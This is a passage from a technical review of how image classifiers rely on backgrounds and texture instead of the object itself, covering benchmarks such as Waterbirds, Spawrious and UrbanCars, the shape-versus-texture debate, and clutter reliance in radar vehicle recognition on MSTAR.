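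Roder and Schweighofer tested automatic feature reweighting, which uses a first network's errors as Just Train Twice does, but retrains only the last layer. Its worst-group accuracy fell to 22.2%. They did not test Just Train Twice, but it would probably fail for the same reason. If every training bird is on its usual background, a network that relies on the background makes few mistakes, and none of them are counterexamples to the shortcut.

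Ordinary image alteration did not help either. The heavy version blended pairs of images, pasted rectangles from one image into another and changed colours. These edits do not separate a bird from its background, and Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the edits made the network rely more on the background.

The two methods that remained effective both use the bird's location. Chang and colleagues' 2021 method uses a full outline of the object in every training image. It creates extra images by replacing the object's surroundings or removing the object, and trains the network to give the correct label only when the object is present. Automated background swapping performed better with much less labelling.

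The experiment was in one way easier than a real case with no counterexamples. Roder and Schweighofer chose each method's settings with the minority groups available, based partly on worst-group accuracy, and reused those settings after removing the groups. A team that had never seen a counterexample could not do this, so the scores may be higher than such a team could expect. The advantage is unlikely to explain such large differences between the methods, because all of them had it.

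### How automated background swapping works

Background swapping was already a known remedy, and Xiao and colleagues had used it on ImageNet-9. Roder and Schweighofer's contribution was to reduce the labelling it requires. Their procedure has four steps:

1. A person marks the object in a few hundred images. For Waterbirds, one annotator divided each of 287 images into a 16-by-16 grid and marked the squares containing bird. This took a little over four hours.
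2. A small network, the detector, learns from these grids and then marks the object in all the other training images.
3. The program cuts out each object, and image-generation software fills the hole it leaves. This produces one collection of objects and another of complete backgrounds.
4. During training, the program repeatedly takes an object, picks a class at random, and takes a background from an image of that class. It rotates, resizes and shifts the object, then pastes it onto the background. The network learns from the result by standard training, with the object's label as the correct answer.

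The detector uses two thresholds. When extracting an object, the program keeps only squares that very probably contain part of the bird, because leftover water or forest would preserve the shortcut. When extracting a background, it removes every square that might contain part of the bird, because the software that fills the hole could otherwise use a leftover wing to draw a new bird.

Nobody has to label the backgrounds. If nearly all waterbirds are on water, taking a background from a random waterbird image is almost the same as choosing a water background. Roder and Schweighofer checked this by using the true background labels instead. With the minority groups removed, worst-group accuracy was 92.2% whether they chose backgrounds by bird class or by true background label. Drawing from all backgrounds regardless of class gave 91.7%.

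They also varied the grid and the rule for marking squares as bird. Coarser grids, with 4 or 8 squares per side, lowered worst-group accuracy substantially, however many images they labelled. Finer grids helped a little if there were enough labelled images. Marking too many squares as bird did little harm, but marking only squares completely filled by bird caused a sharp drop, so annotators should include doubtful squares.

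The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered less. Filling them with scrambled pixels or the image's average colour, instead of using image-generation software, lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Fixed grey or random noise lowered it more.

The result also held for a vision transformer. With no minority groups in the training data, swapping scored 89.8% on the worst group, compared with 21.4% for standard training. Chang and colleagues' method dropped to 45.5%, although Roder and Schweighofer had not retuned any of the methods for the new network.

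Swapping works without counterexamples because a person marks the squares that show the bird, which adds side information that the training set lacks. The labels alone fit more than one rule, as they did with the stars and moons. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) cites the more general result that, without side information, training data cannot always show which cue will remain reliable.

However, swapping can place objects only on backgrounds that appear somewhere in the training images. Waterbirds still contains plenty of water and forest without its minority groups, but a survey with only one kind of ground would lack that variety. Roder and Schweighofer add that the method does not address misleading cues on the object itself, and that unrealistic combinations of object and background could cause new errors in safety-critical uses.

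### Generated dogs and vehicles

Waterbirds may also favour swapping because its test images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, and swapping trains the network on images made in much the same way. Results on datasets without pasted test images are therefore important.

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) made one such dataset, *Spawrious*, with four dog breeds and six backgrounds. A text-to-image model generated each dog and its surroundings together. Lynch and colleagues wanted a harder test because methods already scored so highly on some earlier benchmarks that there was little room for improvement. Those benchmarks also tended to pair each class with a single background.

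Spawrious has two designs, each with three difficulty levels. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own main background in 90% of its training images. The other 10% show a background shared by all the breeds, which therefore doesn't help identify the breed. In the test images, the breeds swap main backgrounds.

In the many-to-many design, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two share another pair. The test swaps the pairs, so each breed appears only on backgrounds it never had in training. A network can use the background to narrow the choice to two breeds, then look at the dog to choose between them. This works perfectly in training, but in the test the background always narrows the choice to the wrong two breeds.

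When Lynch and colleagues released the dataset, no existing method scored above 70% on the hardest version. Roder and Schweighofer found that whether Group DRO helped depended on the dataset's design. Its worst-group accuracy was higher than standard training's at all three one-to-one levels but lower at all three many-to-many levels. The pattern was the same in Waterbirds, where the method helped only if some training images weakened the link between label and background.

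Swapping improved on standard training at five of the six levels. At the hardest many-to-many level, it raised worst-group accuracy from 51.3% to 64.3%, slightly below the 66.7% of Chang and colleagues' method. The exception was the easiest one-to-one level, where swapping scored 88.9% and standard training 89.1%. Some large pretrained models beat all the trained methods on parts of Spawrious, but dogs are common in their training images.

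Roder and Schweighofer also built a vehicle dataset called Spurious Vehicles. A text-to-image model generated 4,096 pictures of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings, with 256 images for each of the 16 combinations of vehicle and setting. Half of the images are for training and validation and the other half for testing, again in the many-to-many design.

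| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard training | 9.5% | 37.9% |
| Group DRO | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| DFR | 9.2% | 54.9% |
| Method of Chang and colleagues | 87.5% | 95.3% |
| Swapping with a learned detector | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| Swapping with full outlines | 90.1% | 96.3% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, and standard training did far worse than that on its worst group. The learned detector needed coarse grids for 400 images, and a segmentation program produced those grids automatically. Full outlines for every training image improved the result by only about 3 points.

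These results are the closest in subject to target recognition, but the vehicles are civilian and the pictures are artificial, with consistent framing and viewing angles. The method's inventors also designed the dataset. The results show that the method can work for vehicles as well as birds when the object is easy to separate from its surroundings. The experiments did not include real photographs of vehicles or images from military sensors.

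### Two shortcuts at once

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, but real images can have several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to test whether suppressing one shortcut makes a network depend more on another. Each picture shows a car pasted onto a background with a second object beside it. The task is to separate "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" cars, such as trucks and vans. The background and the object each usually match the type of car, so an urban car might appear in an alley with a fire hydrant, and a country car on a country road with a cow.

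The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both therefore match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images, only the background is unusual in 4.75%, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in the remaining 0.25%. The appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* gives 4,000 training images per class, so only about 10 images of each kind of car have both an unusual background and an unusual object.

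Worst-group accuracy mostly reflects images where both the background and the second object are unusual, so it does not show which shortcut caused the errors. Li and colleagues therefore measure how far accuracy falls from its level on the training mix when only the background is unusual, when only the second object is, and when both are. A classifier that relied entirely on the second object would pass a test that changed only backgrounds, because the second object would still be the usual one.

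Li and colleagues found that many methods designed to suppress one shortcut increased reliance on the other. They found a related pattern in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to test images raised accuracy on cartons by 40 points for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 52 points for one trained on images with altered textures. The evidence is mixed, though, because the watermark lowered accuracy over all classes by 26.7 points for the ordinary network and by only 17.3 for the other.

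Alavi explains the effect with a simplified model in which each cue counts toward a class. The car's shape always counts toward the right class, while a shortcut counts toward the right or wrong one depending on the image. As an invented example, suppose that shape has a strength of 3, the background 2 and the second object 4.

If only the second object is misleading, the total is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which is positive, so the classifier is right. If training removes the background's contribution, the total becomes 3 − 4 = −1, and the classifier gets these images wrong because the background no longer offsets the misleading object. If both shortcuts are misleading, removing the background's contribution raises the total from 3 − 2 − 4 = −3 to −1, but the answer is still wrong.

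Alavi proves that in this model, removing another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, although it can lower accuracy on particular groups. Alavi also shows that not every shortcut has to be removed, as long as the object's own features outweigh the shortcuts that remain. In simulations with simple linear classifiers, the theory predicted the direction of change correctly in 99.4% of cases. Experiments with deep networks showed the same general pattern.

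In the model, automatic editing can also do harm. If an edit damages the object but keeps its old label, the network learns that the object's features are unreliable. In one simulation with otherwise noise-free data, a single bad edit among 1,000 images reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. Limiting how closely the classifier could fit the data restored some tolerance of bad edits. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, Alavi's editing procedure beat the methods that use group labels when it could choose from a library of exact edits. With edits made by generative software, it improved on standard training in five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits.

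### Problems with Waterbirds

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, report that three landbird species are labelled as waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, an error that other researchers had found in 2022. Correcting it raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 90.6% to 94.1%. This 3.5-point gain is larger than many of the differences between leading methods, so their exact ranking on the original labels means little. The gain is far too small to explain the collapse after Roder and Schweighofer removed the minority groups.

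Background labels can be doubtful too. Qiao and colleagues show a waterbird in a scene that mixes land and water, and argue that it belongs in the minority group despite its background label.

Jo and colleagues also changed the species in the smallest group, waterbirds on land, so that all were waterfowl in training and all were seabirds in the test. Group DRO scored 91.7% on this version, compared with 94.1% on the corrected original. LISA, which blends training images, scored 79.1%, compared with 89.2% on the uncorrected original. A few counterexamples may therefore help a model only with objects that resemble them, which matters if a military team can obtain counterexamples for one vehicle type but not others.

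Another criticism is that the original benchmark's validation set makes tuning easier. It shows each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds, unlike the training set, so researchers can use it to choose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy. This would be much harder with a validation set drawn from the skewed training data. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that they wanted stable settings to compare methods fairly.

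These choices can have a large effect. Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with group DRO after selecting models by worst-group accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training and reached 82.2%, though other settings may also have differed. Results for standard training also vary, from 62.6% in Jo and colleagues' comparison to 74.9% in Qiao and colleagues'. A claimed improvement over standard training therefore depends partly on how well the researchers tuned the baseline.

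Pasting birds onto backgrounds is easier to defend because, although it makes the pictures less realistic, it lets researchers create as many test images as they need for rare groups. For their face and text datasets, Sagawa and colleagues had to use the examples that existed.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on others, and that some benchmarks did not meaningfully measure a method's performance. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the intended use. For a team that has recorded each vehicle on only one kind of ground, the most similar benchmark would be one without counterexamples, where DFR and group DRO did worse than standard training.

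## Are networks biased towards texture, and does that finding apply to radar and infrared?

Background swaps show whether a network uses the object or its surroundings, but not which features of the object it uses. Many researchers believe that networks have a texture bias, meaning that they classify objects mostly by surface pattern, such as fur or scales, while people use shape. This bias could contribute to background reliance, since grass, water and gravel are textures too. The obvious remedy would be to train networks to use shape instead. Both the finding and the remedy come from studies of photographs, and researchers still dispute the finding.

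### The cue-conflict experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested networks on pictures that combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and recorded which class each network predicted.

They made these pictures with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture with the colours and fine patterns of another. The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle. The textures came from 48 pictures, three per class. For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no distinctive surface, so the texture was a picture filled with copies of the object, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the main comparison classified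 every source picture correctly before the pictures were mixed.

Geirhos and colleagues made five pictures for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class, 1,280 in total, and left out the 80 in which the two classes matched. They then calculated

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

An answer counts as shape if it matches the class of the outline and as texture if it matches the class of the surface. Other answers do not count. Ten people did the same task. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then a flash of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons.

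| Viewer | Shape bias |
| --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

People and networks differ very widely, but the score excludes a substantial share of the pictures, which both people and networks failed to assign to either class.

### Training on stylised images

Texture may be another shortcut that networks learn from ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept most of the outlines but meant that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the network's design does not force it to use texture.

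They also reported practical gains. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, a score for finding and naming objects in another photo collection, and error on pictures damaged by noise, blur, bad weather or compression.

| Training pictures for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Object detection score | Error on damaged pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
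| Stylised | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

Geirhos and colleagues found that the last of these recipes raised the score on a second detection benchmark, MS COCO, from 52.3 to 55.2. But training on stylised pictures alone, the recipe behind the 81% shape bias, did not improve detection or reduce the average error on damaged pictures. It reduced errors on noisy pictures but considerably increased them on blurred ones. The gains came from mixing stylised and ordinary pictures, so they may be due more to variety in the training data than to shape bias.

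Style transfer repaints the whole picture, including the background, so stylised training should also make the texture of grass or water less useful to a network. But it may not make the network less dependent on backgrounds. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used image-generation software to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a network has to use the arrangement to tell them apart. It scores a point only if it names both objects correctly, which random guessing among the nine classes would do about 1% of the time.

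An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 17%. Stylised training greatly raised shape bias but had little or no effect on this score. Across the models in the study, the score correlated at 0.76 with a measure of how much a model relies on the object instead of the background in ImageNet-9, while shape bias correlated at only 0.32. The models also differed in size, design and training data, so the stronger correlation doesn't prove that better use of arrangement reduces background reliance. But the results do suggest that an increase in a network's shape bias is a poor measure of progress against background reliance.

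### Texture behind the object

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) challenged the whole finding in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They made three objections to the cue-conflict pictures and the way people responded to them:

- The texture also carried shape and colour. A "texture" made of many bottles, for example, contains the outlines of bottles.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, so it covered far more of the picture than the shape did.
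- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each object, which may have nudged them towards shape.

The second objection has the best support. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) erased the texture outside the object in the original pictures, and the shape bias of a ResNet-50 rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. With a landscape behind the object instead, it was 55.2%. So much of the measured texture bias came from the background, and a network that uses texture from the whole picture would get a low shape bias even if it made good use of the object's outline.

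Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a control experiment. They filled the outline of one object with the texture of another and left the rest of the picture white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. They considered this version harder to interpret because it did not separate texture from shape as clearly.

The objection about icons matters less. When Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and click on the texture, even they showed a substantial shape bias. The icons might have raised the human score somewhat, but they can't have affected the networks, which did not see them. The procedure still makes a difference, though. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) reports that networks preferred shape when the researchers changed the pictures and the task to resemble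 the way psychologists test children.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) support the first objection in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They compared many networks' accuracy on cue-conflict pictures with their accuracy on silhouettes and line drawings. Accuracy on the "shape" in cue-conflict pictures correlated with accuracy on line drawings but not on silhouettes, and accuracy on the "texture" correlated partly with accuracy on shapes. People also disagreed a great deal about which texture they were seeing. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

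Kim and colleagues also object to the formula. A network that gets 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures right has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that gets 80% and 20% right, although the second recognises ten times as many of each. A rise in shape bias may simply mean that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

Their replacement test uses 6,000 pictures from 20 classes, ten with a distinctive shape and ten with a distinctive texture. Each picture shows only one cue, and the score depends on how high the correct class ranks among all the classes the network knows. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of an ordinary ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. That fits Burgert and colleagues' view that the network has no strong texture bias. However, shapes and textures come from different classes, so the balance depends partly on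 how easy the chosen classes are. The test also measures how well a network can use each cue alone, which may differ from how it uses them when they disagree.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed a different kind of experiment, a suppression test. It removes one kind of information from an ordinary photograph and measures how much accuracy is left. They used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 classes, and four edits:

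- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the squares.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the shape of parts such as a head or a wheel, they did the same with a 6-by-6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test and chose from a list of written class names instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of accuracy that remained after each edit.

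| Viewer | Less global shape | Less local shape | Less texture | No colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

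The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without much of the texture, but only 28% when the small squares changed places. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on local shape. The same design with newer training did much better, and the CLIP model came close to people on every edit. (The "standard training" in the table means a basic recipe with few alterations to the images. Both ResNet-50 versions learned from ImageNet.)

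Shuffling also adds artificial lines where the squares meet. To check whether these lines caused the errors, Burgert and colleagues drew them over unshuffled pictures. With a 4-by-4 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 0.81, and shuffling reduced it to 0.55. With an 8-by-8 grid, the scores were 0.54 and 0.07. The lines therefore explain some, but far from all, of the drop in this network's score.

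A more serious problem is that the edits differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measure, a bilateral filter much like the one in the main test left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. A network might lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more of the shape than the filter removes of the texture.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They wanted to compare edits that do equal damage to the information about class, so they built a common scale for that damage:

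1. They converted each picture into a list of numbers with a fixed mathematical procedure that involves no neural network.
2. Using unedited pictures, they found the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 classes.
3. They calculated the separability, J, of the classes: the spread between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes.
4. They repeated step 3 on edited pictures, keeping the same combinations of numbers.

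The damage done by an edit is then

damage = 1 − J(edited pictures) ÷ J(unedited pictures)

Jiang and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to images to reduce texture and warped them to disrupt shape, each at many strengths. They tested five convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, including a ResNet-50. When the blur and the warping did equal damage, all five networks lost more accuracy from the blur. This result contradicts Burgert and colleagues' ranking and supports the original claim that these networks depend more on texture than on shape.

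The correction is worthwhile, but it does not settle the question. Jiang and colleagues changed the edits as well as the scale. A Gaussian blur softens the outlines of small parts, and in Burgert and colleagues' measurements it left only 66% of the shape, compared with 80% for the bilateral filter. A network that relied on local shape would therefore also do worse on blurred pictures. The damage scale also depends on the procedure in step 1, and one that gave more weight to fine detail could produce a different match. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusions hold only for the edits, networks, pictures and measurements they chose.

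### What remains of the texture claim

Defenders of the original claim can also point out that the two kinds of test measure different things. As Jiang and colleagues explain, a cue-conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, and a suppression test shows how much its accuracy depends on a cue in ordinary pictures. A network could depend on both cues and still follow texture when they conflict. The cue-conflict result also extends beyond a few old networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a comparison of 52 networks in which some newer ones, including CLIP, had a stronger shape bias than earlier ones but remained well below people. But many of these comparisons use pictures with the same faults as the originals, so repeating them with more networks doesn't answer the objection about backgrounds.

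In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) looked for texture bias in unedited photographs. They first recorded which object classes a network assigns to pictures of pure texture, such as stripes or honeycomb. They then labelled each photograph with the texture whose typical outputs were most similar to the network's output for that photograph. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with a class's usual texture and photographs with other textures. In a collection of real photographs that networks tend to misclassify, over 90% did not have the usual texture for their true class.

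These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because the texture label comes from the network's own prediction. If the network classifies a photograph as a honeycomb, the method tends to find a honeycomb texture in it, whatever the photograph shows. Graduate students agreed with the method's label in 61% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing, so the method does detect something real. Hoak and colleagues add that the method may respond to texture in the background, whereas people look at the central object, so some of the errors could again be due to background reliance.

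Part of the dispute is over what counts as texture. A patch of scales, an eye and the rim of a wheel are all small details, and researchers can reasonably count some of them as either texture or local shape. The experiments more consistently support a looser claim, that older convolutional networks rely heavily on small details from anywhere in the picture. Newer training methods reduce this reliance. For background reliance, whether a detail is on the object or in the background matters more than whether it is called texture or shape, but most of these tests edit the object and the background together.

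### Aerial photographs

Burgert and colleagues also ran their suppression test on other kinds of image, which brings it a little closer to military sensors. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of fifteen collections, five in each of three fields:

| Field | Collections |
| --- | --- |
| Everyday photographs | ImageNet, Caltech101, Flowers102, Oxford-IIIT-Pet, STL10 |
| Medical images | PathMNIST, RetinaMNIST, BloodMNIST, DermaMNIST, ChestMNIST |
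| Remote sensing (images of the ground from above) | UCMerced, RSD46-WHU, DeepGlobe, PatternNet, AID |

The collections have different numbers of classes, so guessing is easier in some than in others. To compare them, Burgert and colleagues put every result on one scale, where 1 is the accuracy on unedited images and 0 is guessing:

relative accuracy = (accuracy after the edit − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

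Before the images were edited, the remote-sensing networks had an accuracy of 99.2% on PatternNet, 93.4% on UCMerced, 88.5% on AID and 81.8% on RSD46-WHU. The fifth collection, DeepGlobe, allows several labels per image and uses a different score. Smoothing the texture lowered scores substantially on all five remote-sensing collections but had little effect on the everyday photographs. Removing colour also hurt the remote-sensing networks, while shuffling the squares hurt them less than it hurt the photograph networks. Medical networks depended most on colour, with large differences between collections. Burgert and colleagues plot the results over a range of edit strengths, so no single percentage summarises them.

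Some of the contrast arises because the photograph networks that were barely affected by smoothing had been pretrained on ImageNet, while the remote-sensing networks were trained from scratch. Photograph networks trained from scratch were more sensitive to the loss of texture. When Burgert and colleagues pretrained the remote-sensing networks on ImageNet too, edits to texture or colour did up to 20% less damage and edits to shape did up to 7% more, but the general pattern remained.

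The labels in these collections are mostly kinds of place, such as farmland, beach or residential area, and ground texture is a large part of what identifies a field. In vehicle recognition, the same texture is background, so the result doesn't show that a network needs texture to recognise a vehicle from above. It does suggest that networks readily learn ground texture from overhead images when it predicts the label, which is a concern if each vehicle has appeared on only one kind of ground. All five collections consist of colour photographs, so the experiment gives no information about radar or infrared.

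### Bright points in radar

Radar images contain plenty of fine pattern, but little of it is texture like that of fur or paint. Some of it is speckle, a grainy variation that appears because the echoes from many small reflectors within one pixel strengthen or cancel one another. Speckle covers both the vehicle and the ground. The bright points on the vehicle instead come from particular parts of its structure and can reveal its geometry.

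*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) uses a standard method to identify these parts from how the echo's strength changes with the radar's frequency and whether the echo's source has any length.

| Reflecting shape | Frequency dependence | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dihedral (two flat surfaces meeting at an angle) | 1 | Above 0 |
| Trihedral (three flat surfaces meeting in a corner) | 1 | 0 |
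| Cylinder | 0.5 | Above 0 |
| Top hat (an upright cylinder on a flat base) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sphere | 0 | 0 |

A speck a few pixels wide may therefore be evidence of a corner or a curved surface. Burgert and colleagues define texture to include rapid local variation and fine surface detail, so a bright point in a radar chip could easily count as texture. If a smoothing filter lowered a radar network's accuracy, the filter might have removed speckle, the texture of the grass or the structure of the vehicle, and the drop in accuracy would not show which.

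Removing only the speckle is difficult. *FSCE* (2026), which proposes a method for recognising targets in noisy radar images, notes that speckle varies across the image and that existing ways of reducing it often damage structure as well. Stylised training would have a similar problem because it replaces fine pattern everywhere. In a radar chip, it could erase the bright points along with the clutter. A network trained that way might rely less on the ground but also be worse at telling two vehicles apart.

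### Heat patterns in infrared

Infrared cameras lose much of the surface detail that a photograph shows. *Linear Support Tensor Machine* (2016), a study of pedestrian detection, notes that textures visible in ordinary pictures often become faint in thermal ones. *Why are thermal images blurry* (2023) explains that an ordinary thermal camera mixes together variation from material, temperature and fine surface geometry, and that temperature differences usually obscure the geometry. *T²exture* (2026) reports that recovering such detail from ordinary long-wave infrared images is still difficult.

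The patterns that remain can still be useful. In *Deep Thermal Imaging*, Cho, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2018) trained a network to identify materials from the pattern of temperature across their surfaces, using a small thermal camera attached to a smartphone. The network correctly identified the material in more than 98% of images of 15 indoor materials and more than 89% of images of 17 outdoor ones. These were close-up pictures, so a camera on a drone would capture much less detail. But if temperature patterns can distinguish brick from granite, they might help to distinguish parts of a vehicle, and a warm engine compartment could be a clue to its layout. They might equally help a network to identify the ground. A vehicle's heat pattern also changes with the weather and how recently it was driven, so it may be unreliable even if it is genuine evidence.

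Distant targets may have no usable shape. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) gives the usual definition of a small target as one covering less than 9 by 9 pixels. Such a target is typically a bright spot that fades evenly in all directions, with almost no shape or texture, while the vegetation and buildings around it can have complex texture. Training a network to ignore texture might help it ignore the surroundings, but it would have little shape to use instead.

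### Texture on the vehicle and texture on the ground

"Use shape instead of texture" combines two instructions, to ignore the fine pattern on the vehicle and to ignore the fine pattern around it. Only the second addresses background reliance. In visible-light photographs there is a case for both, because a crew can repaint a vehicle or cover it with a net. In radar, ignoring the pattern on the vehicle would discard some of the best evidence of what the vehicle is, but background clutter is worth removing because it can help to predict the label in MSTAR. The case is less clear in infrared, because the value of a heat pattern depends on how stable it is from day to day.

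No one appears to have published a cue-conflict or suppression test on SAR or thermal images, so the texture bias reported for photographs is unproven for these sensors, as is the benefit of stylised training. A direct test would have to edit the vehicle and the ground separately, because editing the whole image might not distinguish a network that uses the vehicle's reflections from one that uses the grass.

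## Do networks trained on radar images of vehicles show the same dependence?

Radar researchers noticed background reliance about fifteen years before ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. In 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach compared recognition results on MSTAR with results on a British dataset from the company QinetiQ, and Schumacher and Schiller returned to the subject in 2005. According to Shaya, they showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test chips. They also warned against assuming that such scores would hold in real conditions. The problem therefore arose before convolutional networks became popular in radar recognition in the 2010s.

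### Hiding one region at a time

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a convolutional network on whole MSTAR chips, then blacked out parts of the test chips (*Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*). They used existing outlines of each vehicle and its radar shadow, and counted the rest of the chip as clutter.

| Visible in the test chip | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Everything | 98% |
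| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

On average, hiding the grass lowered accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised 99% of ZSU air-defence vehicles from the vehicle alone, but only 6% of BTR-70 personnel carriers. It recognised 70% of BTR-70s and 97% of ZIL trucks from the background clutter alone, but Belloni and colleagues suspect that the ZIL result may arise because the network defaults to "ZIL" when its confidence is low.

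This network never saw blacked-out regions in training, so their unfamiliarity probably explains some of the drop in performance. Heiligers and Huizing avoided this problem in 2018 by using cut-out vehicles for both training and testing. Shaya reports that they reached 97.2% with the vehicle alone. Their ordinary network scored 97.6% on whole chips, but a map of the most influential pixels indicated that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. The vehicle's own pixels are therefore enough for a very high score, but a network trained on whole chips may still use the clutter.

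### Sharing out the credit

A network can combine regions, so hiding them one at a time doesn't clearly measure how much each contributes. Li and colleagues, who divided radar chips into target, shadow and clutter, measured each region's contribution with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the three regions, and the winnings are the network's score for the correct vehicle type.

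Let v(T), for example, be the score when only the target is visible and weak random noise replaces the rest. With C for clutter and S for shadow, the value of the clutter is

φ(C) = ⅓·[v(C) − v(nothing)] + ⅙·[v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙·[v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓·[v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each bracket is the amount clutter adds to whatever is already visible. The weights come from the six orders in which the regions could appear. Clutter comes first in two of them, last in two, and second in the other two, once after the target and once after the shadow.

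Belloni and colleagues' accuracies can serve as a worked example, assuming that a blank chip would score 10%. Clutter adds 13 points to a blank chip, 31 to the vehicle, 11 to the shadow, and 65 to the vehicle and shadow together:

13/3 + 31/6 + 11/6 + 65/3 = 33 points

The same calculation gives 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. With clutter's 33 points, these add up to 88, the full rise from 10% to 98%, so clutter accounts for 37.5% of the rise.

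Li and colleagues used the network's internal score instead of accuracy. They applied the method to eight networks and averaged five runs of each.

| Network | Clutter | Target | Shadow | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AM-CNN | 27% | 53% | 20% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31% | 41% | 28% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 33% | 38% | 29% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 34% | 33% | 33% | 95.8% |
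| A-ConvNet | 36% | 45% | 20% | 95.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 36% | 26% | 98.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 95.8% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 50% | 27% | 23% | 98.2% |

In four of the eight networks, clutter contributed more than the vehicle did. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the highest accuracy and the largest clutter share, so picking the network with the best MSTAR score could mean picking the one that relies most on clutter. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, made a similar calculation for six networks and found clutter shares of 24% to 44%.

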